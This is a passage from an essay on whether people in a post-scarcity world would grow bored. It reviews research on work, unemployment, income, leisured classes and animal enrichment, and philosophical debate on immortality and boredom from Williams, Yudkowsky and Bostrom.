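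More than half the participants left alone with their thoughts never pressed the button to shock themselves, and apart from one man who pressed it 190 times, the men averaged one or two shocks. Some were probably just curious. *Why We Get Bored*, Behavioral Grooves' notes to a podcast interview with Westgate, therefore overstates the finding when it says people prefer shocking themselves to sitting alone with their thoughts. In a 2015 study, Havermans and colleagues made people watch the same 85-second clip of indoor tennis for an hour, and more than 90 per cent shocked themselves, 22 times on average. Monotony may therefore be harder to bear than having nothing to do, though that session was also four times as long.

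Most people in rich countries carry a phone, so few have to sit with nothing to do. Yet *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) cites national surveys and a meta-analysis in which boredom among young people increased between 2008 and 2020. Much else changed over those years, so the timing is weak evidence that phones caused the increase. Tam and Inzlicht therefore tested one possible cause, the habit of skipping between and within videos, in seven experiments with 1,223 participants in total.

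In the first study, 140 Americans spent ten minutes on a set of dull videos and ten minutes on a set of interesting ones. They typically skipped to the next video eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one, so boredom made people switch. Other participants expected switching to make them less bored.

Switching between videos to relieve boredom can make it worse. In one experiment described by the Sun Journal, students watched a single video for ten minutes and, in another session, several short ones that they could switch between. They were more bored when they could switch. Skipping around within one video also made people more bored, as did switching when they could choose any video on YouTube. The results were less clear for online articles and for non-students, so the effect may be limited to certain kinds of media or viewers.

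All the accounts of boredom offer some explanation for why switching between videos can bore people. Someone who keeps skipping never pays attention to anything for long, which is enough to bore them on Westgate and Wilson's account. On Kurzban's account, they get bored because the next video might be better than the one they are watching. Switching may also raise the level of engagement that people want. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires*, people who could switch at first found watching especially dull when they couldn't switch afterwards. This looks like the upward shift that Trudel and colleagues describe, though an effect that appears within one session may not last.

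More entertainment relieves boredom when people have too little to occupy them. Tam and Inzlicht's participants were less bored by the interesting videos than by the dull ones, and a charged phone would have helped the passenger on the delayed train. But once people have something good to watch, more choices make it easier to keep looking for something better, and can leave them more bored than if they had watched one video to the end. A post-scarcity world could make every video excellent, which might reduce the urge to skip. It would do less for the clerk who sees no point in copying references, because he is bored for lack of a goal he values, which entertainment would not give him.

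## How people and animals fare when their needs are met without work

No society has ever lived in general abundance, so all the evidence about life without necessary work comes from groups that differ from people in a world of plenty. Unemployed people have free time, but most have lost income and the respect that comes with a job. Aristocrats had income and respect, but lived among people much poorer than themselves.

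| Group | Are their material needs met? | Do others accept that they don't work? | What else is unusual about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed workers | Often only partly | No | Nearly everyone around them works |
| Retired people | Usually | Yes | They are old and have a working life behind them |
| Refugees on rations | Barely | They are not allowed to work | They have lost their homes and cannot leave |
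| Leisured upper classes | Yes | Yes, in their own circle | Their position depends on keeping others out |
| Caged animals | Food and shelter only | Does not apply | They cannot leave or choose their company |

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in the leading economies would live four to eight times as well, and that the struggle for subsistence could be over. He dreaded the adjustment, because people had learned over countless generations to strive and not to enjoy. He pointed to the wives of well-to-do men, who he thought suffered nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. To ease the change, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

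### What unemployment takes away besides pay

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose only large factory had closed. The townspeople did less even though they had far more free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. One woman who had lost her job said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

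Marienthal was also very poor. Families that kept their spirits up had nearly twice as much to live on as those that became apathetic, so hunger and worry may explain much of the apparent effect of idleness.

Jahoda later listed what a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a social identity and regular activity. If she was right, people in a world without jobs would need to find these five things elsewhere. A choir that rehearses twice a week, for example, offers a little of each. The psychologist David Fryer objected that unemployment hurts mainly because people lose control over their lives. In that case, people with a secure income might not miss their jobs much.

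### Paid work and equal cash in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of pay by giving some people money without work. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. The men in the sample typically spent two and a half hours a day doing nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group worked about three days a week, walking round their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. This took two and a half hours a day and paid about 450 taka (roughly 5 dollars) a week. A second group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute weekly survey. The control group received 50 taka for the same survey.

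Hussam's team combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability into one index. Compared with the control group, those who worked gained 0.21 on this index, while those who received only cash gained 0.06, which could have been due to chance. But life satisfaction rose in both the work and cash groups. Cash made these refugees more content but did little for their depression or stress, a pattern similar to that among Swedish lottery winners.

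After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing. About 55 per cent chose the unpaid work over a short survey that paid 200 taka, roughly what the average refugee had in savings.

Relief from boredom does not seem to be the main reason the workers benefited, since those who had been more idle beforehand gained no more than the others. The workers also didn't have many more conversations. The clearest change was in how valuable they felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family if they worked and lower if they only received cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

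Hussam and colleagues suggest that men who expect to be breadwinners find a handout humiliating. If so, part of the benefit of work depends on a custom that might not survive in a world where men no longer earn a living for their families. But the refugees may also have liked being useful, since they believed their records would help aid agencies provide services. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and it lasted only two months. Because 78 per cent of the participants showed signs of depression at the start, people with comfortable lives might gain much less from a few hours of clerical work.

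### How much work is enough

If work improves people's mental health by filling their days, a full-time job should help much more than a few hours a week. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a British survey that followed people from 2009 to 2018. The study compared the same people when they were out of work and when they were working different numbers of hours, adjusting for changes in health, family and household income. The table gives the estimated gains for people who had been unemployed. Mental health is scored from 0 to 36 and life satisfaction from 1 to 7.

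| Paid hours a week | Mental health, men | Mental health, women | Life satisfaction, men | Life satisfaction, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | +1.11 | +0.93 | +0.52 | +0.06 |
| Over 16, up to 20 | +1.45 | +1.06 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Over 36, up to 40 | +1.78 | +1.16 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

Working eight hours a week or less gave men about 60 per cent of the mental-health benefit of a full-time job, and women 80 per cent. The men's figure is imprecise, as the true gain could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 2 points. But men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week, and women's life satisfaction hardly depended on whether they worked.

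Someone who works eight hours a week still has most of the week to fill, so the main benefit of work probably does not come from keeping busy, though a little routine and company may help a lot. The benefit could also come from being able to say that one has a job, which is true even of someone who works one day a week. Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that if machines take over much of the work, governments could share out the rest, even if each person worked only the fifteen hours a week that Keynes predicted. That would preserve the benefit as long as some work remained to share.

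### When unemployed people retire

People who retire from unemployment offer a test of how much social approval matters. They had no job before and have none afterwards, and their days and incomes change little, but nobody expects them to work any more. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, describe the idea roughly as

well-being = what a person gets from goods and free time + how well they meet the norm for their group

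The norm of having a job applies to people of working age but not to retired people, so retiring should raise the second term for the unemployed and leave the first almost unchanged.

Hetschko's team followed Germans into retirement and found that average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 out of 10 among 696 long-term unemployed people, while it stayed at about 7.2 among roughly 2,100 people with jobs. After adjusting for changes in health, income and family, they found that unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. For women without earlier spells of unemployment, the difference was close to zero. The team also reported in a poster that the gain was larger among people who had no choice about when they retired. This makes it less likely that people retired because they were already feeling better.

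Retirement also ends dealings with the employment office, which could itself be a relief. The researchers accounted for whether people had been looking for work, but not for every pressure that officials can apply. But other studies they cite support their explanation. The gap in well-being between people with and without jobs is smaller in regions with higher unemployment and in regions where voters are more lenient about unemployment benefits.

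VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement restores unemployed people's satisfaction to its level before their last spell of unemployment. It attributes most of the lasting psychological harm of being out of work to loss of identity. If that is right, a world in which nobody was expected to have a job would remove most of that harm. But most of these retirees had worked for decades, so the finding may not apply to a 25-year-old who has never worked and has no career to look back on.

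Unemployed people may also be less satisfied with their lives without feeling much worse from day to day. Hetschko and colleagues describe a study by Knabe and others in which long-term unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but had about the same balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings over a day. They felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed.

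### A thousand dollars a month

Researchers can also study life with less need to work by paying people an unconditional income. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

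*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) reports that the recipients, all on low incomes, at first felt much less stressed and had less trouble affording food. But the improvement in stress and mental health lasted only about a year, and the money had no effect on how they rated their physical health, according to the University of Michigan's *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (2024).

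This looks like hedonic adaptation, since the relief faded while the payments continued, but it may have other causes. The trial began during the pandemic, and recipients knew the money would stop, which could have brought their worries back. The trial is good evidence that a moderate income supplement does not permanently relieve poor people's stress. It provides little evidence about people who never have to work, because recipients kept working, at little more than an hour a week less than the control group.

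### People who never had to work

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier (2026) compares two leisured groups, the French court at Versailles and upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s, with working-class Italian Americans in the West End of Boston, who had jobs but took no pride in them. In all three groups, people's standing depended on whom they knew and where they belonged.

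The courtiers at Versailles were rich and had some of the best theatre in Europe, but to judge by their memoirs they were preoccupied with rank and alliances. The duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing questions such as which magistrates could keep their hats on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to plays to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes hinted at an alliance.

The American women whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander interviewed lived more pleasantly. They sat on the boards of hospitals and orchestras and raised money from people like themselves. Most enjoyed this work, but about a third disliked it and did it out of duty. Few cared much whether it achieved anything. One admitted that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

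In the late 1950s, the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among families in Boston who met with their close friends almost every evening to talk. He admired their warmth, but they distrusted outsiders and punished anyone who seemed to be rising above the group. For example, a boy who did too well at school could expect to be bullied mercilessly.

Collier concludes that people do not need work to have meaningful lives, but do need the respect of others. People who cannot earn respect through what they do have to get it from their family or social circle, and then spend much of their energy guarding that circle. Modern jobs let people avoid this, because a waitress or an accountant can earn respect from strangers by being good at her work.

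None of the people in Collier's three cases sank into torpor, and the courtiers were rarely bored. But the cases suggest that free time and wealth do not by themselves turn people towards art or learning. Three cases are too few to prove a general rule, and each has a special explanation. Courtiers competed for lands and offices that only the king could grant. The American women had privileges to protect from poorer people, and the Bostonians relied on one another because they were poor. In a society where everyone was rich, people would have less to lose by admitting outsiders, though they might still compete for rank.

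### When machines took over the housework

Economist Betsey Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* raises a worry similar to Keynes's about wives with nothing to do. She expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to outperform people at intellectual tasks. She fears that the gains could go to a few people for decades, as they did in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but wages hardly did. Or everyone could become richer but lose the purpose, status and community they now get from work.

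For the second fear, she looks back at washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food. These could have freed American housewives from most of their work, but people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. Mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, though much of it no longer seemed necessary. Betty Friedan had described widespread unhappiness among housewives in 1963, calling it "the problem that has no name".

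Friedan's remedy was to give women more to do outside the home, in education, public life and paid work. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. Stevenson notes that women's reported well-being fell in the 1970s and 1980s, though we might expect it to have risen if lack of purpose had been their main trouble. Women may have been judging their lives by higher standards, or have been tired from doing two jobs. Either way, the history is weak evidence that new roles make up for the loss of old ones, and paid work would not be available as a remedy in a world without human labour.

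Stevenson also uses international surveys to separate satisfaction from meaning. In 132 countries, people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer ones were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference in meaning disappeared once researchers allowed for how religious people were. Whether people had felt bored, or proud of something they had done, was only weakly related to how rich their country was. So there is no sign that growing wealth has so far made whole nations bored, although most adults in rich countries still have jobs.

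A Japanese government survey measured *ikigai*, the sense of having something to live for. *Ikigai* was only weakly related to income, and much more closely related to volunteering and taking part in community life. But people who already have a strong sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

Stevenson wants societies to give more honour to parents, neighbours, teachers, artists and volunteers. Collier is more pessimistic about a life built on relationships. They may disagree less than it seems, because several of Stevenson's roles let people earn respect through skill. Families can admire a good football coach they have never met. The danger Collier describes would be greatest if people's standing depended only on their family and friends.

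### Satisfied people with little money

People can also be satisfied with very little wealth. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents for *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024). Most sites had estimated incomes below 1,000 dollars a person a year, and over a third of households received no cash during the study. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as the most satisfied rich countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

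The comparison with rich countries is inexact because the best-known international figures come from the ladder question, while Galbraith's team asked how satisfied people were. In the most recent surveys, answers to the satisfaction question were about one point higher than answers to the ladder question in the same countries. Even with a point subtracted, the four highest-scoring sites would be above 7, a level that only rich countries reach in the ladder surveys.

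Within these societies, people with more possessions were slightly more satisfied, but differences in wealth explained only 5 per cent of the variation between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that family ties, trust and contact with nature may matter, but they did not measure which of these made some villages much more satisfied than others. An earlier study of two countries, *Happy without money*, also reported the highest satisfaction where people used money least.

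These people farm, fish, herd animals and gather food, so they have plenty of necessary work. Their satisfaction is evidence that people can be content without most of what money buys, but it doesn't show that they would be content if nobody needed them. It is equally consistent with the views that people thrive on necessity and that they thrive on company.

### Animals that work for food they could have for nothing

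Experimenters can separate food from effort more cleanly in animals than in people. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a bar for food and then put a dish of the same food in the cage. Most kept pressing the bar for part of their food. Psychologists call this *contrafreeloading*, and they have since found it in pigeons, starlings and several other species. Domestic cats are an exception. In a 2021 study of 17 cats, most preferred a plain tray to a food puzzle.

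Some of the rats' behaviour was probably habit, since those with more practice earned a larger share of their food. Rats are also wary of unfamiliar objects, which could include a new dish. The biologist Ian Inglis and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that animals work to keep learning where food is and how to get it. A wild starling that fed only at the easiest place would be in trouble when the food there ran out.

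Inglis's explanation fits the finding that hungry animals contrafreeload less. An animal that urgently needs food takes whatever is easiest to get, while one that has had enough is free to explore. So meeting an animal's needs may make it more willing to work. That counts against the idea that animals work only when they have to, though pressing a bar takes little effort, and we can't tell from a rat's choice whether it enjoys the work.

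### Mink in bare and enriched cages

Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason tested in 2012 whether well-fed animals with nothing to do are bored or apathetic. They reasoned that an apathetic animal should show little interest in anything, while a bored one should show more interest than usual in everything, even things it would normally avoid. They presented ten stimuli, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral, to 16 mink in bare cages and 13 in cages with water and objects to explore.

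The mink in bare cages approached all three kinds of stimulus sooner, including unpleasant ones, and ate more of the treats they were offered. They also spent more time lying awake, and those that did so most were, on some measures, the keenest to investigate. An animal that looks sluggish may therefore be discontented, although Meagher and Mason say the link between lying awake and keenness to investigate needs to be replicated.

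The mink had food, warmth and safety, but they still sought stimulation and had not got used to having nothing to explore. This supports accounts of boredom as a lasting signal, at least if the mink found their state unpleasant, which their behaviour suggests but cannot prove. It is also evidence that food and shelter alone are not enough to prevent boredom. The mink in enriched cages did not work for their living either, but they showed fewer signs of boredom.

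### Calhoun's mice

In 1968 the American researcher John Calhoun put four pairs of mice in an enclosure about 2.6 metres square, with unlimited food, water and nesting material and no predators. The population reached 620 by day 315 and 2,200 by day 560. By then many males had stopped defending territory, mothers were abandoning or attacking their young, and fights were common. Some males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", only ate, slept and groomed themselves. No pup born after about day 600 survived, and the colony eventually died out.

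The mice had just as much food during the first ten months, when the colony was thriving, as when it collapsed, though popular accounts often present the collapse as proof that plenty leads to decay. But the number of mice had grown, reaching more than 300 per square metre of floor at its peak. The enclosure had nest boxes for more mice than ever lived there, but the mice could not get away from one another. In the wild, young mice that fail to win a territory can leave, but in the enclosure they stayed, and older males attacked them repeatedly.

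Calhoun himself blamed a shortage of social roles, because more young mice survived than the colony had places for. This resembles the worry that people without work would have no place in society. Mice that his colleagues moved to uncrowded enclosures still failed to breed normally. This doesn't clearly support his explanation, because those mice had grown up in the crowd and could have suffered lasting harm there.

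Calhoun had no second colony with the same food but with room to leave, so he could not test whether plenty was to blame. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, so abundant food is unlikely to crowd people together as it did his mice.

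## Whether a long life of plenty would run out of interest

Abundant health care might let people live far longer, and so have more time to tire of everything. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived forever would eventually do so. His essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter Elina. At 342 she has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

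Williams's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has a fixed character.
2. A fixed character has a limited stock of interests.
3. Repetition exhausts every interest in the end.
4. So an endless life must either become tedious or turn into somebody else's.

The interests that matter here are what Williams called *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A man who wants to finish writing a symphony has a reason to be alive next year, whereas he wants lunch only on the assumption that he will be alive at lunchtime. Elina Makropulos still gets hungry, but she has no categorical desires left.

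### Whether every interest runs out

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated. He distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones, as summarised on the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can has no reason to do it twice, but he might enjoy good meals and music indefinitely if he spaces them out. A pleasure can also weaken somewhat after the first time and then level off, so the thousandth bowl of strawberries may be less exciting than the first but just as good as the hundredth.

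Other interests may have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) lists as candidates love, friendship, self-improvement and a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works. Science might run out of important discoveries, but friends keep changing, so there is always more to learn about them.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, use psychological research to distinguish *situational boredom*, a reaction to something in particular, from *habitual boredom*, which pervades a person's life. Repetition can easily cause the situational kind. A woman who has heard the same opera forty times may be bored by it and go for a swim instead. Williams needs to show that she would become bored with everything, and Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that he gives no persuasive reason to think she must.

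Williams also set an unusually high standard by requiring an endless life to contain something that made boredom unthinkable. As Burley (2009) reports, Fischer objects that nobody demands this of an ordinary life. Most people are bored at times and are still glad to be alive.

These replies refute the claim that boredom is inevitable, but they don't show that any particular person would avoid it. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman thinks people might avoid boredom by never running out of projects that suit their personality, by having one project that stays interesting forever, or by forgetting old projects and taking them up again. Each depends on traits that people can't easily assess in themselves. In another paper, Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

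### Changing and forgetting

The premise of a fixed character is the weakest of the three. A woman of 70 may care about nothing she cared about at 10, yet she remembers being that girl, and nobody thinks the girl has died. If people can replace all their interests once without becoming someone else, they can presumably do it several times.

Williams could answer that the changes add up. Suppose a man will love gardening in 200 years, astronomy in 1,000, and in 5,000 something he would now find repulsive. By then he may remember nothing of his present life. To him now, that future is more like having a distant descendant than like surviving. But he doesn't need to want all of eternity now. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. Someone who always has a reason to live through the next stretch never reaches a point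 where death would be better, even if the first and last stages of their life have little in common.

Forgetting can also renew an interest without changing a person's character. A woman who owns 1,000 novels and reads 25 a year takes 40 years to finish them, and by then she will have forgotten most of the first ones. She loses very little by forgetting a plot. If she needed to forget her marriage so that she could fall in love with the same man again, she would lose much more, and Williams's worry about turning into somebody else would apply again.

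### Endless lives and merely abundant ones

Williams's conclusion is about lives that never end, and plenty would not make anyone immortal. Even if every interest runs out eventually, that could take 100 years or 100,000. In the podcast episode *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer himself prefers a very long life to an endless one, because people who could still die would have a way out. That makes Gorman's bet less frightening, since someone who lost it would not have to live forever.

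The argument may still apply to shorter lives, because plenty gives people more free time in which to use up their interests. Suppose a man could enjoy 20 hobbies, each for 10,000 hours. They would last him about 385 years at 10 free hours a week, but only about 64 years at 60. These numbers are invented, and hobbies such as music may never run out, but a person with a life of leisure could run into Williams's problem several times sooner than someone who works.

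In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Cave and Fischer disagree about whether boredom is a serious obstacle to an endless life. Sternberg, who presents a podcast on the philosophy of death, agrees with Fischer that repetition can't exhaust things that are valuable in themselves, but thinks an endless life would lack many goods that mortals enjoy. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) suggests that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That is fair for endless lives, but people with several repeatable pleasures and a few friends have little reason to fear boredom in a life of a century or two.

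### Whether life could improve faster than people adapt

People might avoid boredom and still get used to everything. One commenter on the forum where Yudkowsky published his essays explained the difference with books. A bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, while an adapted person gets a new book every day but no longer feels any thrill.

Yudkowsky asked in 2009 whether a life could keep improving fast enough that the person living it never got used to it. This would require the range of possible experience to grow with resources and mental capacity. He thinks it does, and that it grows faster than brain size. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he thinks humans can have far more than four times as much fun.

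If a life has to improve by a fixed percentage every year, then

years before improvement stops = log(room to grow) ÷ log(1 + yearly improvement)

where the room to grow is the best possible level divided by the present one. Yudkowsky tried several assumptions, beginning with a joke. If an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters as dense as water, it could grow 10⁴⁷-fold before the chemicals collapsed into a black hole. He then supposed that a redesigned brain stored pleasure as a 64-bit number, which can go up to about 10³⁰⁸. Finally, he supposed that the value of a life grew with the cube of the size of the brain, and that the brain could use every atom in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰ of them.

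| Assumption | Room to grow | Yearly improvement | Yudkowsky's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure needs a mass of chemicals | 10⁴⁷ | 10% | Under 1,200 years | 1,136 years |
| Pleasure is a stored number | 10³⁰⁸ | 10% | Under 7,500 years | 7,441 years |
| Value is the cube of brain size, starting from one atom | 10²⁴⁰ | 2% | About 28,000 years | 27,900 years |
| The same, starting from a human brain | 10¹⁶² | 2% | Not given | 18,800 years |

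The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 28,000 years assumes a brain that starts as one atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, so it can grow by only 54 factors of ten, not 80. At about 349 years per factor, that gives 18,800 years. This is still too high, because the speed of light would prevent anyone from gathering matter from beyond our galaxy in that time. The Milky Way has roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms, which lowers the limit to under 15,000 years for one person who owned all of it. If ten people split the atoms equally, each would lose only about 350 years.

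A life that improved by a fixed amount each year, instead of a fixed percentage, could go on for vastly longer. Which kind of improvement people would need depends on how they adapt. Under the formula for the adaptation level, fixed steps are enough, as they were for the salesperson who sold one more encyclopedia each day. But Yudkowsky also cites Weber's law, under which people notice a change only if it is a large enough proportion of what they already have. A gain of 2 is 2 per cent of 100 but only 0.2 per cent of 1,000, and people might not feel the smaller proportion.

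A commenter objected that no rate of improvement would be enough to keep people content, because they would get used to the growth rate, and then to the growth of the growth rate. This is right if people's standards are good forecasts of how well they will do, as in Rayo and Becker's model, and more material resources would not help in that case.

The commenter would settle for a life that varied at random, with swings large enough to keep him interested. Under the adaptation formula, this would not change his average happiness. Each day's feeling moves his adaptation level up or down in proportion, so over any period that starts and ends at the same level, his good and bad feelings add up to zero. Another commenter proposed lowering the quality of life too slowly for anyone to notice and then raising it with a jump. That could work if Weber's law holds, since people would notice the jump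 but not the decline, but they would be no better off in any other way.

### Whether boredom is worth keeping

People who could redesign their brains might prefer to eliminate hedonic adaptation rather than try to outpace it. Yudkowsky hesitated over this because it seemed close to tampering with boredom. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists boredom, with sympathy and consciousness, as one of three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

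He thinks people should not get bored with some of the things they repeat, such as breathing or changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game as a new one until it gains access to its own program and sees the same few steps running over and over. Novelty matters between these extremes, in the games rather than in breathing or thinking. It also has to teach something, so playing one level of a video game for ever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time.

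Every intelligent being needs to explore, but Yudkowsky argues that exploration does not require boredom. He imagines a machine built only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would search hard for better methods at first, search less as its discoveries became less valuable, and eventually repeat the best known method for ever. Agrawal and colleagues' model of boredom has the same implication. The need to explore may therefore explain why our ancestors evolved boredom, but it is not a reason for their descendants to keep it once they have found everything useful.

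Yudkowsky would keep boredom because people now value novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. Commenters doubted that this is true of most people. One pointed out that many are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Another mentioned people who have played the same racing game thousands of times and still enjoy it. A third replied that such lives may vary more than they appear to from outside. But if some people love novelty more than others do, a good future should make room for that taste without treating novelty as necessary to every good life.

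*Utopic Nightmares* proposes editing boredom out, or letting people control when they feel it, once new discoveries no longer improve anyone's life much. A commenter answered that discoveries would never run out. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no fixed set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic, so mathematicians will always have more to do. The essay's author asked whether this would be any more exciting than finding further digits of pi. The commenter replied that a fixed recipe produces the digits of pi, but finding more terms of some other sequences keeps requiring new ideas. One such sequence is the busy beaver numbers, which measure how long programs of a given size can run before they stop.

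Even with an endless supply of problems, a mind of fixed size must eventually repeat itself, because it can be in only a finite number of states. A growing mind can avoid this with little extra memory, since each added bit doubles the number of possible states. But most of the new states might differ as trivially as the colours in Yudkowsky's video game.

The same commenter regarded an unchanging utopia as morally equivalent to death, and would rather die than take a drug that gave endless happiness. Another member of the forum defended boredom less drastically, with a toy theory of an agent that tries to keep its options open. If V is the number of future states it can still reach, then

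feeling = change in V + c

where c is a constant. In a perfect world that never changes, V stays the same and the agent feels c for ever. People suffer when nothing changes, so their c appears to be negative. Someone who edited out boredom would raise c and leave V where it was, so they would feel better without being better off. Boredom may also help people escape from a situation that is better than everything close to it but worse than something further away.

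The theory assumes that well-being consists in having more options, which a defender of editing would deny. It also gives less support for keeping boredom than its author wants. Since c is the same whatever the agent does, raising it does not change which action feels best. An agent with a positive c would be happy in an unchanging world and happier in one that offered something new. It might therefore be possible to remove the pain of boredom and keep the attraction of novelty. The risk is that real people would stop looking for new things, like the easily satisfied agents in Dubey and colleagues' simulations that never found the food. *Utopic Nightmares* agrees that nobody should edit boredom until the consequences are clear.

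### Boredom and boringness

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that something could still be wrong even if the editing worked and nobody was ever bored again. As Chace explains in a review, Bostrom thinks people who could alter their own minds could abolish boredom, because changing the brain can remove a feeling, but not boringness. Boringness is the property of not deserving interest, and an activity may have that property however much somebody enjoys it.

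Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer is a software copy of a man, and he has rewired himself to delight in carving table legs. He has made more than 160,000 of them and is as absorbed as ever. Bostrom considers Peer's life profoundly boring even though Peer himself is not bored.

In the novel, Peer's carving is only a phase. His software gives him a new passion at random intervals, and before woodwork it was mathematics. He avoids monotony by accepting the other half of Williams's dilemma. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how Peer rewrites himself until he is an "endless series of people" joined by the faintest memory, and finally gives up the idea that one person has lasted through the changes.

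Bostrom does not think life in utopia would have to be boring. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes his comparison of such a life to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns. He also suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. If people ran out of art that interested them enough, they could relax their standard a little and learn to appreciate finer differences.

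This last suggestion weakens the distinction between boredom and boringness. If people may change what counts as interesting whenever they run out of interesting things, they can edit boringness away too, and Peer differs from most people only in how far he has gone. Otherwise, someone has to explain where the correct standard of interest comes from. In *Book review* (2024), Bayesian Investor admits that the book left him confused about what kind of interestingness he valued.

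Even if boringness is a defect, it might be a small one. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences could make up for a loss of meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* tries to do this by scoring each life as a weighted sum of pleasure and meaning. It gives 0.58 to a life today and 0.41 to a life with almost no pain and almost no meaning.

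The published scores are consistent with a weight of 0.6 on meaning, with pleasure at 0.7 and meaning at 0.5 today, and pleasure at 0.95 and meaning at 0.05 in the comfortable future. At those levels, whether the future scores higher than today depends entirely on the weight.

| Weight on meaning | Life today | Comfortable life without meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
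| 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Anyone who gives meaning a weight below about 0.36 should prefer the comfortable future, so the calculation restates the disagreement without settling it.

Part of the case against Peer probably comes from imagining how tired we would be of carving 160,000 table legs, when Peer is not tired of it. People make a similar mistake when they imagine walking with a cane and think about the cane far more than its users do. We also tend to judge lives as we judge stories, and Peer's life would make a dull story. So might the life of a monk who has said the same prayers every day for sixty years, but few people would tell him that his contentment was a mistake.

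A better objection concerns the person Peer used to be. A woman who loves discovering things has good reason to refuse a change that would make her love carving table legs instead, even if she knew she would be happy afterwards, because the change would work against something she cares about now. By her own standards, a boring life would be a real loss. This does not give Peer a reason to stop carving, because he no longer has those standards and is not missing anything he wants. To show that his life is defective anyway, Bostrom would need a standard of interest that applies to people whatever they care about, and the table-leg example does not provide one.

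## Whether chosen difficulty can replace necessity

In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (James, 1899), the American psychologist and philosopher William James describes visiting Chautauqua, a summer settlement in New York State. It was close to a utopia, with a college, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week, but as he left he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" and longing for something savage. He found the place too safe and too good, and he missed what he called "precipitousness", meaning struggle, intensity and danger.

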